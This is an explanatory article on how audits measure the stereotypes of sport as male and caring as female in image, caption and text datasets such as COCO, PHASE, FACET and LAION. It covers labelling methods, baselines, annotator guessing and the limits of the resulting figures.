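# Gender stereotypes of sports as male and caring as female in image, caption and text datasets: how they are measured and what audits found

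## What the stereotype is and where it has been measured

Many people associate sports with men and caring for others with women, and the same pairing runs through the photographs, captions and texts that developers use to train AI systems. Researchers measure it with audits, which systematically examine what a dataset contains or how a model behaves. *Run Like a Girl! Sport-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023) compared the names that annotators gave to people playing sports in photographs. Words such as "tennis player" or "surfer" made up on average 46% of the names for men and boys, but 35% of the names for women and girls; the rest were plain words like "man" or "girl". *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested five image generators with prompts about baby care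 that mentioned no gender. About 88% of the usable images showed women.

These two numbers measure different things, since the first is about the words people chose for real photographs of athletes and the second is about who appears in synthetic pictures. The evidence on sports is also more extensive and more direct than the evidence on caring, so a finding about one does not apply to the other.

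### The beliefs that psychologists have measured

A gender stereotype is a widely shared belief about what men or women are like or do, which people apply to individuals whether or not it fits them. *Women at Work* (Heilman, Caleo and Manzi, 2023), a review of research on bias in employment, includes beliefs about personality, thinking, physique, interests and abilities. *Linda's Cars versus Dominik's Dolls*, a study of how trainee educators react to children who break gender norms, adds appearance and behaviour. Including behaviour matters for audits because playing football and feeding a baby are behaviours, not traits. An activity is male-coded if it is associated more with men, and female-coded if it is associated more with women. The association can be held by people or appear in data or a model, and it does not imply that either gender is better at the activity.

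Psychologists also separate descriptive stereotypes (women are caring) from prescriptive ones (women ought to be caring). Counting photographs can provide direct evidence only about the descriptive kind.

Most research sorts gender stereotypes into two groups of traits: agency (ambition, assertiveness and competitiveness), which people ascribe more to men, and communion (warmth, helpfulness and concern for others), which they ascribe more to women. Caring clearly belongs to communion. Sport is less closely associated with agency, and the association depends on the sport. *Teaching strategies for promoting female college students' physical activity* links competitive sports to traits that society approves of in men, and sports with an aesthetic element to traits it approves of in women.

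The usual explanation for these beliefs is that people infer traits from roles. They see women looking after children and conclude that women are caring. Christa Nater and three colleagues tested this with opinion polls from 22 nations in 1995 and 40 nations in 2023. According to the University of Bern's summary, *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society*, the polls reached more than 25,000 people, and most respondents in every nation described women as the more communal gender. The belief was more common where women were concentrated in care and service occupations. That fits the explanation, but a correlation between countries cannot show which causes which, and stereotypes may well also influence which jobs people take.

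The definition does not require a stereotype to be false. "Gender stereotypes are not fiction," Alice Eagly, one of Nater's co-authors, said in Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026); in her view, they represent what people observe every day. Their accuracy is disputed. The Nautilus article *Why Did a Major Paper Ignore Evidence About Gender Stereotypes?* criticised a much-read review, Ellemers (2018), *Gender Stereotypes*, for leaving out 16 studies that had found such beliefs accurate. Even a belief that is roughly right about averages can mislead about individuals, such as a man who is a gifted nursery teacher.

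Schmader and Block (2025), in *Why Do Women Care More & Men Couldn't Care Less?*, report that three-quarters of American adults in 2018 surveys considered women more communal and caring than men, a proportion that had grown over five decades. Fewer than one in ten considered women less competent or intelligent. Men hold about a third of the world's paid care jobs, and less than a quarter in the Americas and Europe. There is little evidence of a matching gap in ability. Differences in empathy are small and vary with the situation, and paying people for accuracy can remove the gap in reading emotions from faces. People in individualist societies treat care as more feminine than people in strongly collectivist ones do.

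Most of this research asks about traits, such as whether women are more affectionate, rather than tasks, such as bathing a patient or driving one to hospital, which leaves a gap for anyone auditing images. *Masculinity in Caregiving* surveyed people in Andalusia who look after someone with multiple sclerosis and asked them to rate care tasks on a scale from entirely masculine to entirely feminine. Twelve tasks leaned feminine, seven leaned masculine and five fell in the middle. Basic daily care leaned feminine, while practical and social support leaned masculine, with emotional support among the exceptions. Answers varied so much that most tasks were rated close to neutral. Even people who provide care every day, then, do not see all of it as feminine.

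Research on sports more often examines the activities themselves, and some of it treats sport as a single category. For *Is sport still a masculine domain?* (2012), Clément-Guillotin, Chalabaev and Fontayne gave 100 students an Implicit Association Test. People taking this test sort words with two keys, and a faster response suggests a closer mental link between the categories that share a key. The students associated sport with masculinity both on the test and when asked directly, and the association on the test was stronger among men. The test compared sport with education, so it measured only how masculine sport seemed relative to education.

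Asked about particular sports, people give a more mixed picture, which Plaza, Boiché and colleagues (2017) compressed into a title, *Sport = Male… But Not All Sports*. Marelić, Đurković and Antekolović (2025), in *Gender Typing of Sports in Croatia*, asked 268 students of kinesiology to call each of 19 sports male, female or equally both:

| Sport | Most common answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
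| Rugby | male | 94% |
| Boxing | male | 87.3% |
| Soccer | male | 59.7% |
| Basketball | equally both | 53% |
| Tennis | equally both | 89.9% |
| Athletics | equally both | 96.6% |
| Synchronised swimming | female | 75.3% |
| Aerobics | female | 78.7% |
| Rhythmic gymnastics | female | 93.3% |

Eleven of the 19 sports fell in the neutral group. Men were more likely than women to call soccer, basketball and tennis male. Having played a sport made almost no difference to how students classified it. These were students at a sports faculty, and a general sample might well have separated male from female sports more sharply.

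Other populations classify some sports differently. In *Social representation of masculine and feminine sports among Saudi adolescents*, about 65% of respondents listed football among masculine sports, but 20% listed it among feminine ones. Gymnastics got 67 mentions as feminine and one as masculine. Respondents in an earlier survey that Marelić and colleagues summarise placed tennis among the most feminine sports, whereas the Croatian students saw it as neutral. Football and rugby are fairly consistently seen as masculine, and gymnastics, aerobics and yoga as feminine, but the classification of many other sports varies. A result for "sports" therefore depends heavily on which sports a dataset contains. For example, the sport words that Harrison and colleagues counted include "skateboarder", "surfer" and "baseball player" but no word for a gymnast or a dancer.

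### From photograph to model

A stereotype can enter a model in several ways. The first is through people's choices about what to photograph and upload, before anyone builds a dataset. Much of the material for the best-known image collections came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Harrison and colleagues trace the shortage of women in the collections they studied to what people uploaded there around the 2010s. They suspect that Flickr's users at the time were disproportionately men, though they inferred this from how the datasets were made and did not survey the users.

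Dataset makers then choose. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) uses the term availability bias for the habit of taking whatever source is most convenient, such as a search engine or an older dataset built for another purpose. The main image collections in this field show how much the choices differ:

- COCO holds everyday photographs from Flickr in 91 predefined categories such as horse, people and laptop. Annotators wrote captions, sentences that describe each image.
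- Visual Genome consists of 108,000 photographs that COCO shares with a larger Flickr archive. Annotators marked and labelled the individual objects and people in each one.
- OpenImages, from Google, is a much larger Flickr collection of about nine million images, with labels for what they show.
- imSitu starts from verbs. Its makers searched the web for images of each action, and annotators recorded who was doing it, with what and where.
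- LAION-400M contains 400 million images with the text that accompanied them on web pages. A model filtered the pairs for how well text and image matched, and no annotator wrote the descriptions.

ManyNames, the subset of Visual Genome behind the tennis-player result, limits how many images it includes of any one kind of object. Its makers set the limit to get variety, but according to Harrison and colleagues it also narrowed the gap between the numbers of men and women.

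After images are selected, people label them, and *Seeing the Unseen* (2022), an examination of five image datasets, treats this labelling as a separate source of error, alongside the category system and the platform that supplied the pictures. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) points out that categories often lack a clear definition and that different people label the same sort of thing differently. Stereotypes can push those differences in one direction because, as Ellemers' review concludes, they affect what people notice about others and how they interpret and remember it. For ManyNames, about 36 people each typed a single name for a highlighted person or object, with no list to choose from. "Woman" and "surfer" are both correct for a woman on a surfboard, so a check for labelling mistakes would accept either word. Only a comparison across many images reveals that annotators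 use one more readily than the other. The annotators came mostly from the United States, so their habits may not match those of people elsewhere.

The last step is training, in which a program adjusts a model until its outputs resemble the examples. Suppose 70% of the skateboarders in a dataset are men. When a skateboarder is too small in an image for the model to detect their gender, it will make fewer mistakes by outputting "man". If it does so every time, its output for these images is 100% male, although the data were 70% male. Researchers use the term "bias amplification" when a model's output is more skewed by gender than its training data. This does not always happen, since a model that reproduces the full spread of answers in its training data can copy the skew without enlarging it.

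What an auditor can test depends on what the model produces. A captioning model writes a sentence about an image, so an auditor can examine the words it uses. An image-text matching model, such as CLIP, scores how well an image and a text fit each other, so an auditor can test whether "a person playing football" scores higher with a picture of a man than with one of a woman. An image generator makes an image from a written prompt, and any person in the image must have a particular appearance even when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Word embeddings are learned from text alone. Each is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways get similar lists, so an auditor can measure whether "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he".

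Girrbach and colleagues note that developers increasingly train new models on synthetic images, so a new model may learn gender stereotypes from another model's images of baby care.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Gender skew in a dataset can mean that women appear less often overall, that they appear less often in a given activity, or that people describe women doing the activity differently from men. Each can be true without the others, but people who write about gender skew often conflate them.

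Whether a dataset skews tennis towards men depends on the baseline, the figure an auditor compares with the female share for tennis. The female share is the fraction of women among the players labelled as men or women. In an imaginary collection of 1,000 people, 300 are women, and 30 of the 100 people playing tennis are women, so the female share for tennis is 30%. Women are underrepresented in tennis if the baseline is one half, but if the baseline is the collection's overall share, also 30%, tennis is no more male than the collection as a whole. Actual participation in tennis is a third possible baseline and could give a different result.

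If annotators called 60 of the 70 men "tennis player" but only 15 of the 30 women, the rates would be 86% and 50%. This difference in wording does not depend on how many women there are. Adding 40 photographs of women would balance the numbers, but if annotators kept their habits, half of the women would still be called just "woman". Harrison and colleagues therefore tested the three claims separately, by counting people, then counting players, then comparing what men and women were called.

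For caring, the expected skew is toward women. If women made up 45% of the people looking after children in the same imaginary collection, they would be less than half of that group, but their share would still be far higher than in the collection as a whole. An auditor who used only 50% as the baseline would report too few women in childcare and miss the stereotype. Wording needs a separate test, such as whether captions call a woman beside a child its mother when nothing in the picture shows that she is. The 88% figure for baby care measures only who appears in the images, not how anyone would describe the men in the remaining ones.

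## Defining the activities and labelling the people

To calculate the female share of an activity, an auditor needs to know which images show the activity and which of the people in them are women. Few datasets come with both kinds of label, so auditors make their own or adapt labels made for another purpose. How they label the images and people can create or hide a skew.

### Four ways to define an activity

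The most direct way to label activities is to give people a list and ask which one a photograph shows. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) did this for PHASE, a set of labels for people in photographs that Google had collected from the web. The ten classes include "Sports", "Helping and Caring", "Household", "Work" and "Dance and Music", so caring is counted separately from housework. Each person gets only one class, so a nurse dressing a wound could be labelled either "Work" or "Helping and Caring", and a ballet dancer is counted under "Dance and Music" rather than "Sports". Three workers labelled each person, and all three agreed on the activity for 61.8% of people and on perceived gender for 92.5%.

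Auditors can also define activities by starting from verbs, as imSitu does. Verbs suit caring fairly well because they can name actions that need no equipment. The auditor still has to check who or what receives the action, since "feed" can apply to a baby or a horse.

Many audits use objects as stand-ins for activities, for example by treating anyone who appears with a surfboard as a surfer. This relies on labels that already exist, but someone carrying a board up the beach is not surfing, and a ball may just be lying in the background. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) built *REVISE*, a tool for finding skews in image datasets, which uses the distance between a person and an object as a sign that the person is using it. They checked this by hand on six kinds of object. For balls, the best cut-off distance gave an average accuracy of 67% on 107 examples, where guessing would give 50%. They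 chose the cut-off on the same examples, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

The last option is to derive the categories from people's own words. Girrbach and colleagues took 1,405 activities from phrases American workers had used to describe what they had recently done, and software grouped phrases with similar meanings into 165 clusters. Nobody had to decide in advance what counts as caring, but the boundaries between clusters depend on the software. In this clustering, about 3% of the generated images for lawn mowing showed women. When the researchers clustered household chores separately, the figure was 15%, because the two mowing clusters contained different phrases.

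### Why lists of objects favour sports

Many sports can be recognised in a picture by their equipment, but caring seldom can. The image dataset COCO provides object outlines for 80 of its 91 categories. *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021) lists most of these 80 by group, with ten under sports: frisbee, skis, snowboard, sports ball, kite, baseball bat, baseball glove, skateboard, surfboard and tennis racket. None of the 80 is a pram, cot, nappy or wheelchair. The closest are objects such as a teddy bear, bed, bottle or spoon, which appear in many pictures where nobody is caring for anyone.

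There is no sign that anyone decided to leave caring out. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the makers combined frequent object names from existing collections with objects that young children had recalled in an experiment, then voted on the resulting 272 candidates. These include a basketball hoop, goal posts and a tennis net, as well as an aardvark and a jetpack, but no pram, cot or nappy. A wheelchair was a candidate but did not make the final list.

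COCO may well still contain pictures of care. Its makers searched for photographs by combining objects with 40 kinds of scene, including "child's room", "playground" and "hospital room". An auditor would have to use the captions to find pictures of care, and the captions have their own vocabulary problem. *Neural Baby Talk* (2018), which describes a captioning model, lists the words that belong to COCO's "person" category. The list includes "skier", "snowboarder", "skateboarder" and "pitcher". For caring, it has "mother", "father" and "doctor", but no "nurse", "babysitter" or "carer". "Mother" is a poor substitute because it names a relationship rather than an activity and already includes a gender, so counting mothers cannot show what share of carers are women.

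Object lists do not cover sports evenly either. Rhythmic gymnastics, aerobics and synchronised swimming, which the Croatian students saw as female, need none of COCO's ten sports objects. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) matches COCO's "sports ball" label to footballs, volleyballs, tennis balls, rugby balls, golf balls and cricket balls, so a single label merges sports with very different gender reputations. A low female share for COCO's sports objects therefore applies only to sports with boards, bats and balls, and it may overstate how male sport as a whole is in the collection.

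### How much "caring" takes in

Even with suitable labels, an auditor has to decide how far caring extends. The clusters that Girrbach and colleagues tested on five image generators show how much depends on this:

| What counts as caring | Type of prompt | Female share |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing jobs | occupation | 96% |
| Baby care | activity | 88% |
| Care jobs | occupation | 86% |
| Looking after pets and other pet activities | activity | 81% |
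| Laundry | activity | 68% |
| Childcare places, such as a playroom | place | 60% |

An auditor who counted only the care of people could still report anything from 60% to 96%. Some of that range comes from the type of prompt. Prompts about occupations generally produced more extreme results, and "a person in the playroom" is not necessarily looking after anyone. Including pets would hardly change the number, but a picture of a woman with a cat is not evidence about caring for people.

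Including housework has a larger effect, and the direction depends on which chores are counted. The unweighted average female share for baby care and laundry is 78%. Adding lawn mowing, at 15%, lowers the average to 57% and almost eliminates the strong skew towards women. The choice of activities also affects results for sports. The female share was about 2% in the football cluster but 83% in a cluster of physical activities that was largely yoga.

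Pictures of care are also hard to label because they usually contain two people. To give each image a single gender, Girrbach and colleagues discarded every image that showed both a man and a woman. Their cluster of activities that parents do with sons then had a female share of about 2%. They point out that the prompts contain the word "son", but the filter probably also lowers the share, since it removes a picture of a mother with her son and keeps one of a father with his son. It would also remove a photograph of a female nurse with a male patient. An auditor who wants to know who does the caring has to label the gender of the carer rather than of the whole picture.

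### Labels from captions, annotators and classifiers

Gender labels come from three sources, of which existing captions take the least work to use. The usual rule for COCO marks an image as male if at least one of its five captions contains "man" and none contains "woman", and as female in the reverse case.

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, compared this rule with workers' direct judgements. Three workers looked at each of 28,315 people, marked with a box in COCO photographs, and labelled the person's apparent gender as male, female or unsure. For the 5,413 images that the caption rule had labelled, the workers' labels agreed with the rule on 66.3% and disagreed on 1.4%. The researchers judged that the remaining 32.3% could not reliably be given a single gender label, for instance because the person was too small or the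 image showed both men and women.

So the caption rule rarely labels a recognisable woman as a man. Its main fault is assigning a gender to images that give no good basis for one. It also misses many images, correctly labelling only 3,591 of the 10,780 to which Zhao and colleagues could give a gender label.

Those gaps may not be random. "A surfer rides a wave" contains neither "man" nor "woman", and Harrison and colleagues found that annotators use names like "surfer" more often for men. In her master's thesis, *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava (2019) found a similar habit in COCO. She took images of one person in which at least four of the five captions used words for the same gender and none used words for the other. The fifth caption was neutral for 39% of the men and 31% of the women. If the habit extends to images where all five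 captions are neutral, the rule would lose more men than women and so raise the female share.

Asking annotators directly avoids this problem but leaves some people without a gender label. In the labels that Zhao and colleagues collected, 47.4% of people were male, 23.7% were female and 26.6% were "unsure"; for the rest, the annotators reached no consensus. Women therefore made up one third of the people with a gender label. Contradictory answers were most common for children, for people with hidden faces and for those whose looks go against gender norms, such as women with short hair. This is a problem for both caring and sports, because pictures of caring often include a child and players in some sports wear helmets that hide their faces.

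Labelling people in millions of images is practical only with a classifier. Girrbach and colleagues used one to label people cut out of the generated images. They first tested it on 229 photographs of single people, and it matched the human label for 228. Every photograph in the test had a gender label from a person, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier labels people whose gender is unclear. The test also measured only whether the classifier agreed with an observer.

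Random mistakes in labelling gender make a skew look smaller. Suppose 10% of the footballers in a collection are women and a classifier mislabels 5% of the people of each gender. It correctly labels 9.5% of all the footballers as women, but also labels as women another 4.5% who are men, so the measured female share is 14%. Mistakes that follow a stereotype make the skew look larger and are harder to spot.

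### When the activity decides the gender

An audit that takes gender labels from captions can mistake an annotator's stereotype for a fact about the photographs. For example, a photograph might show a distant snowboarder in a helmet, goggles and a thick jacket, with nothing to indicate whether the person is a man or a woman. An annotator who thinks of snowboarders as men writes the caption "a man on a snowboard". The auditor's rule finds the word "man" and labels the image male, so the image is counted as evidence that snowboarders in the dataset are men.

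Wang and colleagues examined the gender labels on images in which a person's gender was unlikely to be identifiable. They selected images where the person covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or where software could not detect a face. The label was male for 77% of these images in COCO and 69% in a sample from OpenImages.

About two thirds of the people to whom Zhao and colleagues could assign a gender were male, so an annotator who guessed in proportion to the rest of COCO would choose "man" about 67% of the time. The 77% exceeds that baseline by about ten percentage points, rather than the 27 points suggested by a comparison with one half. The selection is also rough, because software may fail to find the face of a woman with her back to the camera even though her gender is obvious to a person. The actual gender of the distant people is unknown.

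In these hard-to-identify cases, male labels were 2.9 times as common as female ones on outdoor sports fields and in parks, and 4.5 times as common in outdoor transport scenes, but only 1.2 times as common in shopping and dining scenes. Annotators may have been guessing from the surroundings, or more men may really have been on the sports fields. Either would produce this pattern, so the ratios can't be used to tell which happened.

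Bhargava got closer to the annotators' reasoning by comparing what five people wrote about the same picture. For one small, obscured snowboarder, two wrote "woman", two wrote "man" or "guy", and one wrote "snowboarder". For a surfer in rough water whose gender is equally hard to see, three wrote "man" and two wrote "person". For someone wrapped in a blanket in bed, three chose a female word and two wrote "child". She judged that annotators guessed "man" more often overall, but did not find a way to count these guesses.

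Some annotators mislabelled people even when their gender was clear. Two of five called a woman carrying a surfboard a man. To measure such mistakes, Bhargava assumed that if four captions agree, they are right. By this measure, the fifth caption called a woman a man in 77 images and a man a woman in 47. All five captions used a male word in 5,058 images and a female word in 3,012, so the error affected about 2.5% of the women's images and 0.9% of the men's. Both rates are low, which fits the 1.4% disagreement that Zhao and colleagues found. Most labelling problems involve people whose gender is unclear.

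Conflicting captions can reveal only some of the annotators' guesses about gender. If all five annotators assume a distant surfer is a man, they all write "man", and the image's label looks like one of the most reliable in the collection.

Annotators who guess "man" when they can't tell a person's gender can lower the measured female share. In an invented example, a dataset contains 100 snowboarders, 30 of them women. The gender of 60 people is visible, and 18 of those are women. The other 40, including 12 women, are too well covered to tell. Annotators label the visible people correctly, but label 36 of the covered people "man" and four "woman". The measured female share is then 22% (18 + 4 out of 100) instead of 30%. The count of women is about a quarter too low, which makes the dataset look more stereotyped than it is.

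For caring, the same mechanism would raise the measured share of women. Suppose 60 of 100 people looking after children are women, and 40 of the 100 are hard to identify. If the visible group contains 36 women and annotators write "woman" for 32 of the others, the measured share is 68% instead of 60%. This is a prediction, because the evidence of guessing comes from sports, transport and a few domestic scenes that don't show caring, such as a person asleep in bed. No finding like the 77% exists for carers, and an annotator who generally writes "man" might even guess in the other direction.

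### Cropping, "unclear" and repeated judgements

One remedy is to hide the activity from the people who label gender. Garcia and colleagues showed workers only the part of the photograph containing the person when asking about gender, then showed the full photograph in a later round when asking about the activity. Zhao and colleagues left the surroundings visible, so context could more easily have influenced their gender labels.

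Cropping helps classifiers too. Bhargava compared a captioning model, which sees the whole image, with a gender classifier she trained on crops. Accuracy for women rose from 66% with the captioning model to 83% with the classifier, while accuracy for men stayed at about 86%. Cropping may not explain all of the gain, since the captioning model also had to write an entire sentence. Cropping did little for people whose gender was unclear. The classifier recognised only 47% of them as such, and labelled 48 people male and 22 female.

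A crop still contains clothes and equipment, such as a snowboarder's helmet or a nurse's uniform. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found that their gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on its own test images but sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

An "unclear" option addresses the guessing more directly. In the snowboarding example, it would remove the 40 covered people and leave 18 women out of 60, or 30%. This is correct only because the covered group had the same proportion of women as the visible one. If 20 of the 40 had been women, the true share would have been 38%, but the audit would still have reported 30%. Without assumptions about the covered people, an auditor could say only that the share lies between 18% and 58%. Reporting how many people were unclear in each activity is therefore useful,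 particularly when the proportion is as high as the 26.6% in COCO.

Using several annotators catches careless mistakes and individual quirks. In PHASE, annotator agreement on Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for gender and 0.65 for activity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a majority vote cannot remove a belief that the annotators share, because three people who all think of snowboarders as men will agree with one another.

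### What two labels leave out

All of these audits sort people into men and women. The labels record how someone looks to an observer, who may be wrong about that person's identity, and they leave out nonbinary people. Adding a third label does not solve this, because being nonbinary has no particular look. When Girrbach and colleagues gave their classifier a "nonbinary" option, it assigned that label to 332 of about 5.7 million people in generated images, but such a count cannot be used to estimate how many nonbinary people a dataset contains.

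Asking people how they identify is the better practice for photographs of real people, as Girrbach and colleagues say, but it is hardly possible for millions of pictures from the web. An audit of sports or caring therefore counts nonbinary people as men, as women or as "unclear", and cannot show how the dataset portrays them.

The two labels also affect people who do identify as men or women. If observers disagree about the gender of a short-haired woman on a football pitch, most audits drop her from the count. This leaves the women who look most conventionally feminine. If female athletes are more likely than other women to be dropped, the measured female share for sports will be too low.

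## Counting men and women in images of sports and caring

Auditors calculate the female share of an activity with a simple formula:

female share = W / (W + M)

W and M are the numbers of women and men doing the activity, as labelled by annotators. Some audits put men in the numerator instead. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) does this for the images that contain each of COCO's 80 objects and reports an average of 0.65, or an average female share of 35%.

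### Sports in web photographs

For PHASE, Garcia and colleagues labelled 35,347 people in 18,889 web photographs. Besides sports, caring and the other activity classes described earlier, annotators could choose "Eating", "Personal Care", "Posing", "Transportation" or "Other". They saw 26.9% of the men and 5.1% of the women as doing sports. These are fractions of each gender, so the female share for sports has to come from the totals:

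- PHASE contains 12,406 women, and 5.1% of them is about 633.
- It contains 22,491 men, and 26.9% of them is about 6,050.
- The female share for sports is 633 / (633 + 6,050), or 9.5%.

Most of the labelled photographs are a random sample from a much larger collection, so another sample would have given a slightly different share. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the collection's true share. The usual approximation is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share and n is the number of people. Here the margin is 0.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from 8.8% to 10.2%.

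That interval is slightly too narrow, because the formula treats every person as an independent draw. The people doing sports came from only 3,807 photographs, and teammates usually have the same gender. Counting each photograph as one observation widens the interval to roughly 8.5% to 10.4%, still far below 35.6%, the female share for everyone in PHASE. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for wrong labels.

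The activity list could exaggerate the gap in sports because each person gets only one class, but this cannot explain much of the difference. Annotators chose "Posing" for 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men, so a woman smiling at the camera with a tennis racket may not count under sports. Without the people who were posing, sports would still account for about 34% of the men and 9% of the women.

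Garcia and colleagues conclude that PHASE, their set of web photographs, is less balanced overall than COCO. Men outnumber women by 28.5 percentage points in PHASE, compared with 23.7 points in the COCO labels that Zhao and colleagues collected. But among people with a gender label, women make up 35.6% in PHASE and 33.3% in COCO, so PHASE is slightly more balanced by this measure. The gap in points looks smaller in COCO because more than a quarter of the people have no gender label, which lowers the percentages for both men and women.

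LAION-400M, a newer and far larger collection, is closer to an even split between men and women. Girrbach and colleagues used a classifier that labelled about 42% of the boxes drawn around people as men and 35% as women. Across all activities, women therefore made up 45% of the boxes with either label.

### Differences between sports

PHASE puts all sports in one class. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, published separate counts for several of them. FACET is a set of 31,702 photographs that Meta built to test whether vision models work equally well for different groups. Trained annotators drew boxes around 49,551 people and gave each a class, such as "skateboarder" or "nurse". They also recorded whether the person looked more stereotypically male, more stereotypically female or outside that binary. Their counts give these female shares:

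| Class | Women | Men | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer player | 34 | 1,102 | 3% |
| Ballplayer | 62 | 1,145 | 5% |
| Basketball player | 134 | 1,479 | 8% |
| Skateboarder | 88 | 818 | 10% |
| Runner | 117 | 469 | 20% |
| Climber | 92 | 355 | 21% |
| Gymnast | 316 | 252 | 56% |
| Cheerleader | 314 | 78 | 80% |

The two ends of the table match what people believe about these sports, but in the middle, the photographs of basketball and running are more skewed toward men than people's beliefs are. About half of the Croatian students in the survey described earlier called basketball equally male and female, and nearly all said the same of athletics, but women are only 8% of FACET's basketball players and 20% of its runners.

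FACET includes only photographs whose captions contained words related to its 52 classes. It excludes any photograph with more than five matching people, which probably removed many pictures of whole teams. Because the sports photographs were not selected at random, the shares describe FACET better than they describe the billion-mask collection it came from.

There are many photographs of women playing these sports. *Women Sport Actions Dataset for Visual Classification Using Small Scale Training Data* (2025) describes a collection with 679 images of women's football and 797 of women's basketball. Collectors can evidently find images of women's football when they look for them, so the count of 34 women in FACET reflects what people upload and how dataset makers select from those uploads.

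### Who is using the ball?

When Wang and colleagues ran REVISE on COCO, they found that men appeared more often on sports fields, in scenes of water, ice or snow, and with sports equipment and vehicles. Women appeared more often indoors, in shopping and dining scenes, and with furniture, accessories and appliances. Google Research's *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data* found a similar split in COCO's captions, where "skateboarding", "surfing" and "snowboarding" were associated with "man", and "shopping" and "cooking" with "woman".

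These two results are not independent because REVISE takes its gender labels for COCO from the captions. An annotator who assumes that a distant surfer is a man therefore affects both audits.

Counting objects also misses who is using them, which is the problem that REVISE's distance measure addresses. Its formula is:

distance = d / √(P × O)

Here d is the distance in the image between the centres of the person and the object, and P and O are the fractions of the image that the person and the object cover. Things far from the camera look both smaller and closer together, so dividing by size is meant to give an estimate of the real distance.

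In OpenImages, the numbers of men and women pictured with an organ (the musical instrument) did not differ significantly, but this measure showed that the men were closer to it. Wang and colleagues looked at the photographs and found that the men tended to be playing the organ, whereas the women were often just in the same space. Something similar may well happen with footballs and tennis rackets, but the example Wang and colleagues give is the organ.

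The formula overcorrects for size, which matters for sports. Suppose a player covers 16% of a square image and a ball covers 1%, with their centres a fifth of the image's width apart. The result is 0.2 / √(0.16 × 0.01), or 5. That is below 7.63, the cut-off that worked best for balls in the researchers' check, so the player counts as using the ball. If the photographer stands twice as far away, both areas fall to a quarter and the distance in the image halves. The result doubles to 10, and the same player counts as a bystander. Photographers often shoot sports from the stands, so the measure could misclassify many players. It would also distort the comparison between men and women if photographers tend to shoot them from different distances.

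A dataset could have equal numbers of men and women in sports clothes and still show them differently. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate men in sports uniforms from women in sports uniforms in OpenImages, using features of the scene, and then looked at the images it classified correctly with the most confidence. In these images, the men were typically playing outdoor sports such as baseball, while the women were typically playing an indoor sport such as basketball or wearing swimsuits. These images are more extreme than average because they are the clearest cases for the classifier, and they do not show what proportion of the women were in swimsuits.

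### Predicting gender with the person covered

Another approach is to hide the person and test how well a model can still predict the gender label. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this for COCO and OpenImages in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, training a new classifier for each version of the images.

They report the results as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the classifier gives a higher score for "female" to a randomly chosen image labelled female than to a randomly chosen image labelled male. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. In COCO, 69.2% of the images they used were labelled male, so a classifier that always answered "male" would have an accuracy of 69.2% but an AUC of 50%.

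| What the classifier received (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's exact shape covered | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the image | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The size and position of that rectangle | 58.0% |
| The average colour of the image | 58.0% |

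In OpenImages, the object list and the covered person each gave an AUC of about 63%, so the surroundings are less informative there.

The classifier predicts gender from the object list by giving each of COCO's 80 objects a weight. Skateboards, snowboards and ties were among the strongest predictors of a male label, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears were among the strongest predictors of a female one. With only 30 objects chosen at random, the classifier still reached an AUC of 66.8%, so it did not depend on a few objects. Meister and colleagues also removed objects in order of weight, and the AUC fell. That order mixes sports equipment with ties and handbags, so the drop doesn't show how much of the result is due to sports.

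An AUC also cannot be converted into a female share. If a classifier predicted gender in PHASE only from whether a person is doing sports, its AUC would be only about 61%, even though women are just 9.5% of the people doing sports. This is because most people of either gender are doing something else, and the classifier would have no information to distinguish them. Conversely, many weak cues unrelated to sports could add up to a high AUC.

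Part of the 70.8% comes from the person's size and position, which the rectangle still shows, rather than from the background. COCO's caption-based labels also distort the result. When annotators guess "man" for snowboarders whose gender they can't see, a snowboard predicts that label even if the photographs are balanced between men and women.

That probably doesn't account for the whole result. Meister and colleagues trained a classifier on COCO images with the person covered, and it reached 60.7% on OpenImages, where the gender labels do not come from captions. Some of the link between gender and surroundings therefore carries over to a collection with a different kind of label.

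### Who fills more of the frame?

Meister and colleagues found that women in COCO take up more of the image than men, covering 18% on average compared with 13%. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite in the same collection, with men covering 26.8% and women 13.8%. They also found that the men were closer to the centre. Three researchers worked on both papers, but neither paper explains the conflict.

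The gender labels probably don't explain why the two teams' results differ, since both teams derived the labels from captions. A mistaken swap of the two genders by one team wouldn't fully explain it either, because the averages for men and women combined also differ. If about two thirds of the people are men, the average person covers roughly 22% of the image by Wang and colleagues' figures and 15% by Meister and colleagues'. The teams probably measured different people or measured area differently. For instance, one could have used only the largest person in each image while the other used everyone.

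Meister and colleagues' version fits their other results better. The poses their classifier rated most male showed smaller figures in action, such as playing a sport or jumping, while those it rated most female showed larger figures standing still. They also suggest that average colour predicts gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields and many of the women are photographed up close. However, Garcia and colleagues found no big difference in size or position in PHASE.

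The disagreement affects the counts of people doing sports. PHASE leaves out anyone who covers 5,000 pixels or fewer. If men playing sports tend to be small in the frame, this rule removes more men than women, and the true female share for sports is somewhat below 9.5%.

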